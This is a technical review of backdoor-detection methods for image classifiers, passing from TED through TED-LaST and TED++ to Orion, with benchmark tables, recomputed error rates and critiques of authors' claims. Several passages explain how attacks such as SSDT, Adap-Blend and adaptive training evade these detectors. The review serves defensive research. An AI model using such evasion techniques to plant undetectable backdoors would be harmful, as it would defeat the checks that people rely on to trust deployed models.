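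The attack worked well on all three image collections. On GTSRB traffic signs, the network classified 99.31% of triggered pictures from the victim class as the target class. It still correctly classified 97.57% of triggered pictures from other classes and 94.98% of pictures with someone else's trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 98.86%, compared with 99.10% for a network without the backdoor, so a user who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect it. The largest loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures was 0.82 percentage points, on CIFAR-10.

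### Five detectors on the same backdoor

Mo and colleagues then ran TED and four earlier detectors on SSDT: Beatrix, SCAn, STRIP and SentiNet. STRIP blends the input with other pictures and treats an unchanged answer as a sign of a trigger. SentiNet looks for a small region of the picture that determines the answer on its own. They gave each detector 1,000 clean images and set its threshold to reject 5% of trigger-free images during fitting. The test set had 2,000 images with a working trigger, 1,000 with no trigger, and 1,000 with an inert trigger, meaning a trigger on a picture from a class where it has no effect. The table gives the percentage of each group that each detector rejected.

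| | TED | Beatrix | SCAn | STRIP | SentiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST:** working trigger | 100 | 82.50 | 44.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| No trigger | 5.00 | 4.55 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| Inert trigger | 1.30 | 4.27 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| **CIFAR-10:** working trigger | 100 | 90.00 | 36.50 | 0.00 | 6.75 |
| No trigger | 5.50 | 4.15 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 4.50 |
| Inert trigger | 4.00 | 46.65 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 5.00 |
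| **GTSRB:** working trigger | 100 | 100 | 99.50 | 0.50 | 5.25 |
| No trigger | 4.59 | 4.10 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Inert trigger | 0.90 | 62.55 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

TED rejected every picture with a working trigger. A detector that rejected 5% of inputs at random would catch 5% of the attacks. SentiNet was close to that rate throughout, and STRIP was below it, so STRIP rejected triggered pictures less often than clean ones. This makes sense because an SSDT trigger works only on the exact picture it was made for, and blending in another picture breaks it. Even when Mo and colleagues gave STRIP a large advantage by blending only with pictures from the victim class, it could not separate triggered pictures from clean ones on MNIST.

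The results for Beatrix and SCAn are more mixed. Both detectors did poorly on MNIST, and SCAn caught little more than a third of the attacks on CIFAR-10. On the traffic signs of GTSRB, however, Beatrix rejected 100% of the attacks and SCAn rejected 99.5%. Judged by detection, Mo and colleagues' claim that SSDT can invalidate all the leading detectors is therefore too strong for GTSRB.

On GTSRB, Beatrix wrongly flagged 62.55% of pictures with inert triggers, which do not change the network's answer. When Mo and colleagues plotted the Gram features that Beatrix uses, these pictures formed a group well away from the ordinary ones, which shows that the trigger still disturbs the activations. TED flagged only 0.9% to 4% of these pictures because it takes its reference class from the network's answer. The network still labels a stop sign with an inert trigger "stop sign", so TED searches for stored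 stop signs nearby and finds them at every layer.

These false positives have a large effect on the published summary figures. On CIFAR-10, TED's precision was 95.47% and Beatrix's was 77.99%, but half of the harmless pictures in the test carried an inert trigger. If all the harmless pictures had been ordinary ones, the rejection rates in the table would imply a precision of about 94.8% for TED and 95.6% for Beatrix. Harmless pictures with the attacker's trigger should be rare in practice, since an ordinary user has no reason to send one, and some defenders would want to hear about them. TED's better detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10 seems to me a stronger argument for it than its fewer false positives on these pictures.

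The paper is unclear about how many clean images TED used for this. The description of the test gives 1,000 for every detector, but an appendix gives TED 200 each on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (20 per class) and 1,000 on GTSRB. If the appendix is right, TED achieved its result on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the clean images the other detectors had.

Mo and colleagues also tried SSDT on larger images, with 200 clean images per class. TED's AUROC was 0.9972 on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On PubFig, which has 83 classes of celebrity faces, it was 0.9296, which is good, but clean and triggered scores still overlapped noticeably. They also fitted TED on 200 images from ten ImageNet classes and applied it to ten different classes, where it detected 93.5% of the attacks and rejected 3.5% of the harmless images. Normal paths therefore seem to be similar across classes,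 which helps explain why one PCA model can serve them all.

### Attacks on which TED does not lead

Mo and colleagues designed the SSDT attack to expose the weakness of single-layer detectors, so TED naturally looks best against it. They also tested TED on attacks published by other researchers, where the differences are smaller.

Against the input-dependent triggers of Nguyen and Tran, which work on pictures from any class, Beatrix detected more.

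| | TED, CIFAR-10 | Beatrix, CIFAR-10 | TED, GTSRB | Beatrix, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 91.60% | 99.00% | 98.00% | 99.80% |
| Precision | 99.34% | 95.40% | 100% | 99.80% |

The two detectors had different false-rejection rates on CIFAR-10, though. Beatrix's was about 4.8%, while TED's precision implies only about 0.6% if half of its test pictures were triggered. A looser threshold would have let TED catch more attacks, possibly as many as Beatrix, so the table does not show which detector separates the two groups better on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, both rejected almost no clean pictures, and Beatrix still did slightly better.

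SCAn was designed to detect TaCT, Tang and colleagues' source-specific attack with a fixed trigger. For this attack, Mo and colleagues fixed the detection rate and compared how many clean pictures each detector rejected at that rate.

| False-rejection rate needed | TED, CIFAR-10 | SCAn, CIFAR-10 | TED, GTSRB | SCAn, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To detect 95% | 0.75% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.32% |
| To detect 99% | 2.00% | 0.48% | 0.90% | 1.10% |

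SCAn was better on CIFAR-10, especially at the higher detection rate, and TED was slightly better on GTSRB. A defender could not set thresholds this way because they would have no triggered pictures. TED has a practical advantage not shown in the table, because it judges each input separately from the start, while SCAn has to collect triggered pictures first.

In a composite attack, the trigger is a piece of the picture itself, pasted back onto it, so the attack adds nothing foreign. On CIFAR-10, at a false-rejection rate of 5%, TED detected 94.73% of these pictures and Beatrix detected 92.11%. TED's AUROC was 0.9849 and Beatrix's was 0.9688.

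TED did worse on TaCT in a later test. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-ran it with 20 clean images per class in *TED++*, which proposes a successor. On CIFAR-10, TED's AUROC was 0.9996 against SSDT but only 0.7428 against TaCT and 0.8988 against the input-dependent attack. An AUROC of 0.74 is hard to reconcile with detecting 95% of attacks at a false-rejection rate of 0.75%. Researchers who propose a new method have less reason to tune the old one carefully, but two of them also wrote the TED paper. The difference may come from the network or from details of the attack. Either way, TED's performance on the hardest attack in the original paper does not reliably predict its performance on a simpler one.

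### How many layers, and which kinds

By default, TED uses the output of every convolutional layer. For the network used on CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues plotted paths of 17 ranks, one per layer. With 200 stored images, each new picture requires 3,400 distance calculations, and the defender has to keep the activations of every stored image at all 17 layers.

TED may work with fewer layers. When Mo and colleagues reran it on SSDT with a random quarter, half or three quarters of the convolutional layers, its accuracy on harmless and triggered pictures together stayed mostly above 90%, and its precision stayed above 95%. The digit network has only two convolutional layers, so TED caught every SSDT attack on MNIST using a path of two ranks. On an even simpler digit network, with two fully connected layers and no convolutions, TED caught 99.5% of TaCT's triggered pictures, and it rejected none of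 the ordinary pictures and 2.5% of those with an inert trigger.

These results fit the idea that a triggered picture's path differs from normal over a long stretch of the network. If it differed at only one or two of the 17 layers, a random quarter of the layers would often not include them.

The kind of layer used can matter more than the number of layers. Mo and colleagues first added the outputs of the ReLU layers, which set negative activations to zero, and then those of the fully connected layers near the end of the network. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10.

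| Attack and network | Convolutional only | With ReLU | With ReLU and fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDT, 18-layer network | 0.9953 | 0.9953 | 0.9954 |
| Composite, 18-layer network | 0.9494 | 0.9766 | 0.9852 |
| Composite, 4-layer network | 0.7422 | 0.9466 | 0.9849 |

Reading extra layers made no difference for SSDT. For the composite attack, it helped a little on the deep network and a lot on the shallow one. Mo and colleagues suggest that a shallow network's convolutions don't extract features well enough for nearest neighbours to be informative, and they recommend reading all layers of such networks.

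The last figure in the table is also TED's AUROC in the comparison with Beatrix on the composite attack. If that comparison used the four-layer network, TED won only because it read all the layers, since its AUROC with the default setting, 0.7422, is far below Beatrix's 0.9688. A defender could not discover such a problem in advance, so reading every layer looks safer, and there is no sign in the three rows that additional layers do harm. This differs from the federated-learning case, where joining the activations of several layers into one long vector hid the attack. TED reduces each layer to one rank and standardises it, so a layer with many large activations cannot dominate the others.

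Reading every layer takes extra memory. *TimeGuard* (2026), a study of models that forecast time series, ran TED on 20 evenly spaced layers of one model but only five layers of two others because of memory limits.

### The assumption behind the method

TED assumes only that, at some layers, a triggered input is not among the clean inputs of the target class. This is weaker than the assumption it replaces, that clean and triggered inputs lie apart in a chosen layer. Mo and colleagues give two reasons to expect TED's assumption to hold. Early layers respond mainly to shape and texture, which an inconspicuous trigger changes very little, so a triggered cat image should still have cats as its neighbours there. Later layers gather each class into increasingly tight clusters, so the triggered image must join the dogs before the end of the network to be classified as a dog.

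The method needs clean examples labelled with the classes that the network predicts, so the ranks have no reference if a model has no classes. Forecasting models, for example, have none, so *TimeGuard* had to create labels with a clustering algorithm before it could run TED on them. In a talk on the method, Mo and colleagues said it needs about 20 clean samples per class. They also acknowledged that the rank of the single nearest neighbour may not be the best measure of closeness.

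The cat and dog example shows two weaknesses of that measure. If one of the stored dogs looked like a cat, it could be the triggered cat's nearest neighbour at layer 1, and the rank there would drop from 4 to 1. The rank also doesn't measure how far away the neighbour is. An input far from all the stored pictures still has a nearest one, and if that one is a dog, the rank is 1. Le and colleagues identify this second weakness as the main reason TED fails on some attacks.

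The reasons for the assumption are plausible but do not prove it. Training does not force a picture of a cat with the trigger to stay near other cat pictures at the early layers. It usually stays there because ordinary training does not push it away sooner. SSDT is a weak test of this because its four requirements constrain only the network's final answers, not the path a picture takes through the layers.

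An attacker who knows about TED could add such a constraint. Ranks come from sorting, so the attacker cannot train against them directly and needs a substitute, such as a penalty on the distance between triggered and clean activations. Mo and colleagues tried three penalties of this kind on MNIST, and TED still detected every attack. They acknowledged that a future attack would defeat TED if it kept triggered inputs among clean inputs of the target class at every layer while the backdoor still worked. *TED-LaST* (2025) later described TED as vulnerable to attacks that adaptively distort these neighbour relations.

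## When triggered inputs take a nearly normal path

TED detects triggered inputs by their ranks, which are higher at some layers than those of clean inputs. An attacker can shrink this difference by arranging the training data so that the network represents triggered and clean inputs alike. The difference is also less reliable when the defender has only a few clean examples, because the ranks of clean inputs then become erratic. Two successors to TED appeared in 2025. TED-LaST, from June, addresses such attacks, and TED++, from October, tries to solve both problems.

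### Training data that makes the trigger less conspicuous

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, first confirmed that triggered inputs form a separate group under a varied set of earlier attacks. They then designed attacks that weaken this separation by changing only the training data. They loosen the link between trigger and label, so the network has to rely partly on the rest of the picture. They also vary how the trigger appears, which makes triggered inputs less alike and keeps the attack effective. Later papers often test two versions: Adap-Blend, whose trigger is a faint overlay on the whole picture, and Adap-Patch, which uses small patches.

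Concealment makes the attack less successful on some datasets. In the networks that Le and colleagues trained to test TED++, Adap-Blend sent 86.9% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures to the target class, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary overlay. On GTSRB traffic signs, it still succeeded 99.2% of the time, so concealment hardly reduced its success there.

Adap-Blend makes detectors that read a single layer less effective. When Yang and colleagues searched poisoned CIFAR-10 training sets, Beatrix found 96.2% of the images with an ordinary overlay but only 40.8% of those from Adap-Blend, and it flagged 4% to 5% of clean images in both cases. The other detectors in their comparison found between 0% and 98.6% of the Adap-Blend images, and their own method found the most.

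The original TED paper did not include these attacks, although they had been published a year earlier. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used TED to clean training sets, and TED's results against Adap-Blend varied greatly with the setting. In one setting, TED found 86.2% of the poisoned examples and flagged 13.5% of the clean ones. In another, it found 27.5% of the poisoned examples and flagged 28.9% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than picking examples at random.

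### TED-LaST: one detector per class and weighted layers

TED fits a single model of normal paths to clean inputs from all classes, but classes differ in how their inputs move through a network. Suppose clean aeroplanes have ranks of 1 or 2 at some layer, while clean cats, which look like dogs, have ranks anywhere from 1 to 12. A triggered picture that the network labels "aeroplane" and that has a rank of 8 would look ordinary among clean inputs from all classes but very odd among aeroplanes. TED-LaST therefore sorts the clean paths by predicted class, gives each class its own detector and threshold, and compares an incoming input only with clean inputs that received the same label.

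The second change is to use a cumulative topological distance, so several small departures can add up to a high score even when none would stand out alone. This is useful against attacks like Adap-Blend, which leave small traces in many places.

TED-LaST also gives some layers more weight than others, and it takes the weights from modularity, a measure that researchers use to find communities in networks. If every input is a point and links join neighbouring points, then

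modularity = share of links that join points of the same class − share expected by chance.

If ten classes have equally many links, a tenth of the links would fall inside a class by chance. A layer where 90% of the links stay inside a class would then have a modularity of 0.8, and a layer where 25% do would have 0.15. The first layer separates the classes well, so a high rank there is informative, while in the second even clean inputs have neighbours from every class.

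The weights depend on how well each layer separates clean classes, so the defender can compute them without knowing the attack. But this separation is only an indirect guide to where an unknown trigger leaves a trace. Clean classes usually separate best near the end of the network, where a triggered input's representation may already resemble those of the target class.

*TED-LaST* tests the method on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and 100 classes of ImageNet, and introduces a strengthened adaptive attack. For Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, the test set had 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered inputs, and the preset false-rejection rate was 5%. The F1 score rose from 69.4 with TED to 93.7 with TED-LaST. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it does not directly measure how many triggered inputs the detector missed or how many clean inputs it rejected.

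Both rates follow from F1 and precision when the test has equally many clean and triggered inputs. Let *t* be the detection rate, *f* the false-rejection rate and *P* the precision. Then

*P* = *t*/(*t* + *f*) and F1 = 2*Pt*/(*P* + *t*),

and solving for the two rates gives

*t* = *P* · F1/(2*P* − F1) and *f* = *t*(1 − *P*)/*P*.

| | Precision | F1 | Detection rate *t* | False-rejection rate *f* |
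|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED | about 0.88 | 0.694 | 0.611/1.066 ≈ 57% | 0.57 × 0.12/0.88 ≈ 8% |
| TED-LaST | about 0.94 | 0.937 | 0.881/0.943 ≈ 93% | 0.93 × 0.06/0.94 ≈ 6% |

TED missed more than two in five triggered pictures. TED-LaST missed about one in fifteen and also rejected fewer clean pictures, so the improvement does not come from a looser threshold. Both detectors exceeded the 5% target for rejecting clean inputs.

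Splitting the clean examples by class leaves fewer paths for each model. A defender with 200 clean pictures divided evenly among ten classes has 200 paths for TED's single model but only 20 for each of TED-LaST's ten models.

### What a rank means when there are few clean examples

Fewer examples also make the ranks less informative. With 20 stored inputs from each of ten classes, the average rank at a layer that does not separate the classes is about 9.6, far below the worst possible rank of 181. With two stored inputs per class, the average at such a layer is 7 and the worst possible rank is 19. An ordinary input would get a rank of 15 or more there about 8% of the time by chance.

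The model of normal paths also gets worse, because with two stored inputs per class, each can be compared with only one other from its class. If that other input is an unusual picture, the path looks unusual. The defender must learn how roughly 17 layers normally vary together from only 20 of these paths.

In tests by Le and colleagues on CIFAR-10, TED's mean AUROC over nine attacks fell from 0.8696 with 20 clean examples per class to 0.6924 with two. On GTSRB it fell from 0.9518 to 0.6500. With two examples per class, the AUROC against an ordinary overlay on GTSRB was 0.14. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means TED usually scored triggered signs as more normal than clean ones.

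### TED++: a tube around the clean activations

Ranks also don't reflect distance, and Le and colleagues argue that this matters more as the number of dimensions grows, because the distances from a point to its nearest and farthest neighbours become more alike. They plotted the activations of a backdoored 18-layer network in two dimensions and described a common pattern. Triggered inputs start among the clean ones, then drift into empty space, where the nearest stored input can still belong to the target class. They rejoin the clean inputs near the end of the network.

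TED++ first checks whether an input is close enough to its class to be ranked. Le and colleagues treat the clean activations of a class at one layer as lying on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. They surround this surface with a tube whose thickness matches the normal spread of clean inputs.

The defender cannot see the surface, so TED++ estimates the thickness from the stored inputs. It finds the stored input of the predicted class that is closest to the new one. It then measures the distances from this neighbour to the stored inputs nearest to it in the same class, using half of the class by default, and takes the largest as the tube's radius. Le and colleagues' formal definition differs a little. It takes the largest distance between any two of the new input's nearest stored inputs in a class, and then the maximum over all classes. With two stored inputs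 per class, half the class is a single input, so that definition has no pair to measure, and the first version must be closer to what they ran.

If the new input is farther than the radius from the nearest stored input with the same label, TED++ sets its rank at that layer to the total number of stored inputs. Otherwise it keeps TED's rank. Suppose the defender has three stored cats and three stored dogs, and the dogs lie within 10 units of one another at some layer. A triggered cat labelled "dog" lies 40 units from the nearest dog and 55 from the nearest cat. TED gives it rank 1, the best possible, and TED++ gives it rank 6.

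If a small share of the class sets the radius, the tube is so thin that clean inputs fall outside it. If the share is near 100%, one odd stored picture can widen the tube until triggered inputs fit inside. Le and colleagues found that shares between 50% and 90% worked best against an ordinary overlay on CIFAR-10.

TED++ then scores the whole path *R* by its reconstruction error. It puts the first few principal directions of the clean paths into a matrix *U*. The score is

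*e* = ‖*R* − *UUᵀR*‖²,

the squared length of the part of the path that those directions cannot reproduce. If clean paths varied only at layer 1, a departure of 9 ranks at layer 1 would add nothing to the score, and the same departure at layer 2 would add 81. TED's own score would treat the two departures more alike once it had put the layers on a common scale. TED++ rejects the input if *e* exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets to limit false alarms among the clean examples.

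### How much the tube helps

The table gives mean AUROC over the same nine attacks for different numbers of clean examples per class.

| | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED, CIFAR-10 | 0.8696 | 0.8360 | 0.8296 | 0.6924 |
| TED++, CIFAR-10 | 0.9923 | 0.9853 | 0.9665 | 0.9459 |
| TED, GTSRB | 0.9518 | 0.9369 | 0.9065 | 0.6500 |
| TED++, GTSRB | 0.9795 | 0.9658 | 0.9575 | 0.8783 |

On CIFAR-10, TED++ did better with two examples per class than TED did with 20. This was not the case on GTSRB, where the TED++ score fell by about 0.08 when the number of examples per class dropped from five to two.

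Le and colleagues also compared TED++ with IBD-PSC, a detector by Hou and colleagues. IBD-PSC amplifies the activations at several of the network's normalisation layers and checks whether the network stays confident in its original answer, rather than following the input's path. The network tends to stay confident on a triggered input, because the trigger's effect is so strong, and to lose confidence on a clean one. The next table shows the AUROC for each attack on CIFAR-10, with five clean examples per class for TED and TED++.

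| Attack | TED | IBD-PSC | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 0.9680 | 0.9960 | 0.9944 |
| Ordinary overlay (Blend) | 0.9920 | 0.9950 | 0.9208 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.9652 | 0.9736 | 0.9172 |
| Trojan | 0.6288 | 0.9650 | 0.9424 |
| Input-dependent (Nguyen and Tran) | 0.8148 | 1.0000 | 0.9988 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.8636 | 0.8856 | 0.9964 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.6228 | 0.8588 | 0.9308 |
| Source-specific (TaCT) | 0.6860 | 0.8344 | 1.0000 |
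| Source-specific and input-dependent (SSDT) | 0.9248 | 0.4853 | 0.9980 |

IBD-PSC has the higher AUROC on the first five attacks, averaging 0.986 against 0.955 for TED++. TED++ has the higher AUROC on the other four, by a very large margin on SSDT. A source-specific trigger works only in combination with the rest of the image, which probably makes the network's prediction easier to disturb and removes the signal IBD-PSC relies on. Because the two detectors are weaker on different attacks, a defender who is able to run both has some reason to do so.

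TED beat TED++ on the ordinary overlay and on warping in this table. With five examples per class on GTSRB, it also beat TED++ on the fixed patch, 0.9566 to 0.9380, and on SSDT, 0.9996 to 0.9576. It led on SSDT at all four numbers of clean examples tested on GTSRB. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, IBD-PSC beat TED++ on three of the four attacks that Le and colleagues tried. The exception was SSDT, where TED++ reached only 0.7920 and IBD-PSC 0.3350.

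### When whole classes are missing

TED++ needs at least two clean examples of the class that the network predicts, but a defender may have none for some classes. If the predicted class is missing from the clean set, TED++ instead computes the path for the most probable class that is present.

With five examples per remaining class, removing 40% of the classes lowered the mean AUROC from 0.9665 to 0.8801 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.9575 to 0.8694 on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC barely fell for Adap-Patch (0.9888) but dropped to 0.7772 for the ordinary overlay. On TinyImageNet, with two examples per class, the mean rose from 0.8096 to 0.8753. Le and colleagues attribute the rise to the ranks being less noisy with fewer classes.

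The workaround could fail badly if the missing class is the attacker's target. Suppose the defender has no clean pictures of dogs, and the model labels a triggered picture of a cat "dog". If "cat" is the next most probable class, TED++ will compare the picture with clean pictures of cats, and its path may look normal. An average over randomly missing classes would hide this failure, since most missing classes are not the target.

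### The size of the tests

Le and colleagues report AUROC and F1 but not the detection rate at a fixed low false-rejection rate. A detector with a high AUROC can still detect few triggered inputs at such a rate. In a November 2026 test in *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues adapted IBD-PSC to a model that operates a computer by reading screenshots and clicking. Against one attack, IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.895 but detected only 2.6% of triggered steps at a false-positive rate of 1%.

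The TED++ paper does not state how many inputs the tests used, but the code that Le and colleagues released uses 50 test samples by default. Fifty clean and 50 triggered inputs make 2,500 pairs, so without ties an AUROC must be a multiple of 1/2,500, or 0.0004. Every figure for TED and TED++ in the CIFAR-10 table above is a multiple of 0.0004, which is consistent with the default.

In a test of that size, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03 by the usual approximation. The difference between 0.9944 and 0.9960 on the fixed patch is therefore not meaningful, but the differences on SSDT and TaCT are far too large to be chance. The choice of stored pictures adds more noise. Against warping on CIFAR-10, TED's AUROC was 0.8660 with 20 examples per class, 0.7556 with ten and 0.9652 with five, although using fewer examples should not improve detection.

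The F1 scores allow a closer look. If a detector rejects *T* of 50 triggered inputs and *F* of 50 clean ones, then

F1 = 2*T*/(*T* + *F* + 50).

For SSDT on CIFAR-10, TED++ has an F1 of 0.9174, or 100/109. The only whole numbers that fit are *T* = 50 and *F* = 9, so TED++ caught every triggered picture but rejected 18% of the clean ones. For Adap-Blend, its F1 is 0.8909, or 98/110, which corresponds to 49 triggered pictures caught and 11 clean ones rejected, a false-rejection rate of 22%. TED's F1 on Adap-Blend is 0.0370, which corresponds to one triggered picture caught and three clean ones rejected.

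The calculation works for eight of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10, all except warping. Across these eight, TED++ would have rejected 51 of 400 clean pictures, or about 13%. These counts depend on an inferred test size, but they suggest that part of the lead in F1 comes from a more permissive threshold. The lead in AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so TED++ does separate clean and triggered pictures better. Le and colleagues also report too high a mean F1 for TED++. They give 0.9581, but the nine values in the row average 0.921.

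With only 50 clean inputs, a single false rejection changes the rate by two percentage points, so these tests are too small to show whether TED++ would work at a false-rejection rate of 1%. *TED-LaST* used 1,000 clean inputs, which is enough to measure such a rate much better. Le and colleagues did not include TED-LaST in their comparison, so it is unclear which successor is stronger.

### Whether an attacker can make the path inseparable

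Le and colleagues make the broad claim, based on their results, that an attack with "perfect inseparability" in the hidden representations "has proven infeasible", and that the trajectory of any poisoned input inherently differs from a benign one. Their best evidence comes from the attacks of Qi and colleagues, which aimed at inseparability. With 20 clean examples per class on CIFAR-10, TED++ had an AUROC of 0.9984 on Adap-Blend and 0.9928 on Adap-Patch. So those attacks did leave a detectable trace, which older detectors had missed.

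But an attack can succeed without making triggered inputs perfectly inseparable from clean ones, as long as many of them score below the threshold set by the false-rejection rate the defender will accept. More than two in five did in the test of TED against Adap-Blend above.

A triggered input's path doesn't have to differ from the clean paths TED++ compares it with. Suppose a trigger makes the network classify a cat as a dog. The triggered cat has to look different from a clean cat at some layer, since the network gives them different answers, but TED++ compares it with clean dogs. At early layers cats and dogs overlap, so the triggered cat can lie inside the dogs' tube even if the attacker did nothing to put it there. By the last layer it has to be near the dogs. Its path is visibly abnormal only if the network separates cats from dogs before the trigger takes effect.

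Later attacks have produced triggered inputs whose paths look normal to the original TED. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a backdoor that an attacker plants while compressing a finished model. TED caught 9.9% of its triggered inputs in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, and between 0.02% and 92.94% across nine combinations of network and dataset. The paper suggests that the attack spreads its influence over all the layers, which leaves little difference between clean and triggered paths. IBD-PSC also performed poorly against the newer attack in *Checkerboard* (2026), detecting 2.7% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures at a false-positive rate of 5.15%, fewer than random rejection at that rate would catch.

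Each time, defenders have regained some of their ability to detect triggered inputs. But all nine attacks used to test TED++ predate it, so their designers could not have trained a network to keep triggered inputs inside the tube. Given this evidence, it would be fairer to say that such evasion is "not yet achieved" than to call it "infeasible".

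## Paths described by interim predictions, neurons and connections

TED and its successors describe an input's path by its rank among clean examples at each layer. Other detectors record the answer the network would give at each layer, or which neurons and connections most influence the final answer. Some of these methods test a single input and others test a whole model, so a false positive can mean rejecting one clean request or an entire clean model.

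### Reading a prediction at each stage

In *Orion*, Huang, Wang and colleagues attach small side networks to a classifier at evenly spaced layers. Each side network shrinks the activations at its layer and passes them through one fully connected layer, which gives a probability for every class. The defender trains the side networks on clean images and leaves the original weights unchanged. Four to six side networks worked best in a test on CIFAR-10.

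A triggered cat that the network labels "dog" should look like a cat to the early side networks and like a dog to the late ones. Orion, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2023, measures this change in three ways. If *F*ᵢ is the list of probabilities from side network *i* and *F*ₙ is the final output, then

consistency = Σ ‖*F*ᵢ − *F*ₙ‖₁,

stability = Σ (1 − cos(*F*ᵢ, *F*ᵢ₊₁)),

determinacy = Σ (highest probability in *F*ᵢ), counting only side networks whose answer differs from the final one.

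The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. Despite their names, all three measures are higher for suspicious inputs. The anomaly score is consistency + 2 × stability + 6 × determinacy.

The determinacy term is there because early side networks misclassify some clean images that are hard to classify. They tend to do so with little confidence, whereas side networks confidently classify a triggered image of a cat as "cat" until the trigger takes effect. In this invented example, each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of "cat" and "dog".

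| | Side network 1 | Side network 2 | Side network 3 | Final | Consistency | Stability | Determinacy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered cat | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0, 1 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 1.70 | 15.4 |
| Hard clean dog | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 1 | 2.4 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 6.0 |

On consistency alone the triggered cat scores 1.7 times as high as the dog, and on the full score 2.6 times as high.

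Orion rejects inputs that score above a threshold, which the defender sets so that 95% of the clean reference images pass. Huang, Wang and colleagues tested it on 500 clean and 500 triggered images per attack, using 1% of the training set as reference data (500 images for CIFAR-10). The false-rejection rates in the table are derived from the precision and detection rate they report. The "feature-hidden" attack trains the network so that triggered and clean images have similar representations.

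| Attack and dataset | Beatrix, detection | Beatrix, FRR | Orion, detection | Orion, FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-specific (TaCT), CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 5.4% | 97.0% | 0.2% |
| Input-dependent, CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 6.2% | 99.8% | 2.0% |
| Feature-hidden, CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 15.9% | 98.6% | 6.6% |
| Source-specific (TaCT), GTSRB | 70.8% | 2.8% | 83.6% | 3.4% |
| Feature-hidden, GTSRB | 29.4% | 24.5% | 85.8% | 4.2% |
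| Warping, TinyImageNet | 75.3% | 16.0% | 75.4% | 9.8% |

The feature-hidden attack defeats Beatrix, which examines the last convolutional layer. Orion still detects most of the attack's inputs because their difference from clean inputs is not yet hidden in the early layers. On TinyImageNet, Orion wrongly rejected about one clean image in ten, twice the intended share. The backdoored network there classified only 45% of clean images correctly, so its interim predictions probably changed from layer to layer even without a trigger. None of the six attacks in the study was both source-specific and input-dependent, the combination that TED was designed to detect.

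Orion needs at least a few clean images of every class. Its precision implies that, with 0.1% of the GTSRB training set (about 39 images for 43 classes), it rejected between 29% and 35% of clean signs, depending on the attack. Some classes had no image, so the side networks could not learn to recognise them.

The method adds little computing time. On one graphics card, it added 1.7 milliseconds per image to a 16-layer network and 0.8 to a 56-layer one. The side networks increased the number of parameters from 15.3 to 15.5 million in the first case and from 0.9 to 1.5 million in the second.

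Orion can also guess the original class of a rejected input by taking the class predicted most often by the side networks whose output differs from the final one. The guess was correct for about 80% of images with simple triggers and about 20% of those from the source-specific attack. A system could return the guess instead of refusing the request, but that would make false rejections worse. When Orion rejects a clean image that the network classified correctly, the guess is always wrong because the vote excludes the network's final prediction.

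In an adaptive attack, the attacker trained the backdoor together with a set of side networks so that their early predictions matched the final one. Orion's F1 score fell to 6.7% when it used the attacker's side networks, but was 97.2% when it used side networks that the defender had trained on other clean data. The defence worked because the attacker had optimised against different side networks from the defender's. An attacker who trained against many different sets might do better, but the study did not test this.

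### Contribution as activation times weight

Side networks show when the prediction changes but not which neurons change it. A detector can find those neurons by multiplying each neuron's activation by the weight of its connection to the next layer, which measures how much the neuron passes on.

Take a network with two hidden layers and three inputs: the strength of cat-like features, the strength of dog-like features, and a trigger that is 0 or 1. All constants are zero, and every neuron outputs zero if its input is negative. The connections and their weights are:

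- cat features → P (1), P → U (1), U → cat score (2)
- dog features → Q (1), Q → V (1), V → dog score (2)
- trigger → R (3), R → V (2)

A clean cat has cat features of 2 and dog features of 1. P is then 2 and Q is 1, so U is 2 and V is 1. The cat score is 4, which is higher than the dog score of 2. The next table adds the same cat with the trigger, and a clean dog with cat features of 1 and dog features of 3.

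| | P | Q | R | U | V | Cat score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Cat with trigger | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Clean dog | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

When the trigger is present, Q contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to V and R contributes 3 × 2 = 6. V then contributes 7 × 2 = 14 to the dog score. Of those 14 points, 12 come along the path trigger → R → V and 2 along the ordinary dog path. The trigger path is inactive in both clean pictures. When active, it contributes twice as much as the strongest path of a real dog.

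This calculation finds the trigger path only if the detector has an input that contains the trigger. In the clean cat picture, R is 0, so its contribution is 0. Another measure of contribution is the slope, which is how fast the output would change if a neuron's activation rose a little. Raising R by 1 would add 2 × 2 = 4 to the dog score, while raising Q by 1 would add only 2. By this measure, R is more influential than Q even in a clean picture, so a defender with no triggered inputs can use the slope to search for a hidden path.

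### CatchBackdoor: searching a model for the trigger's path

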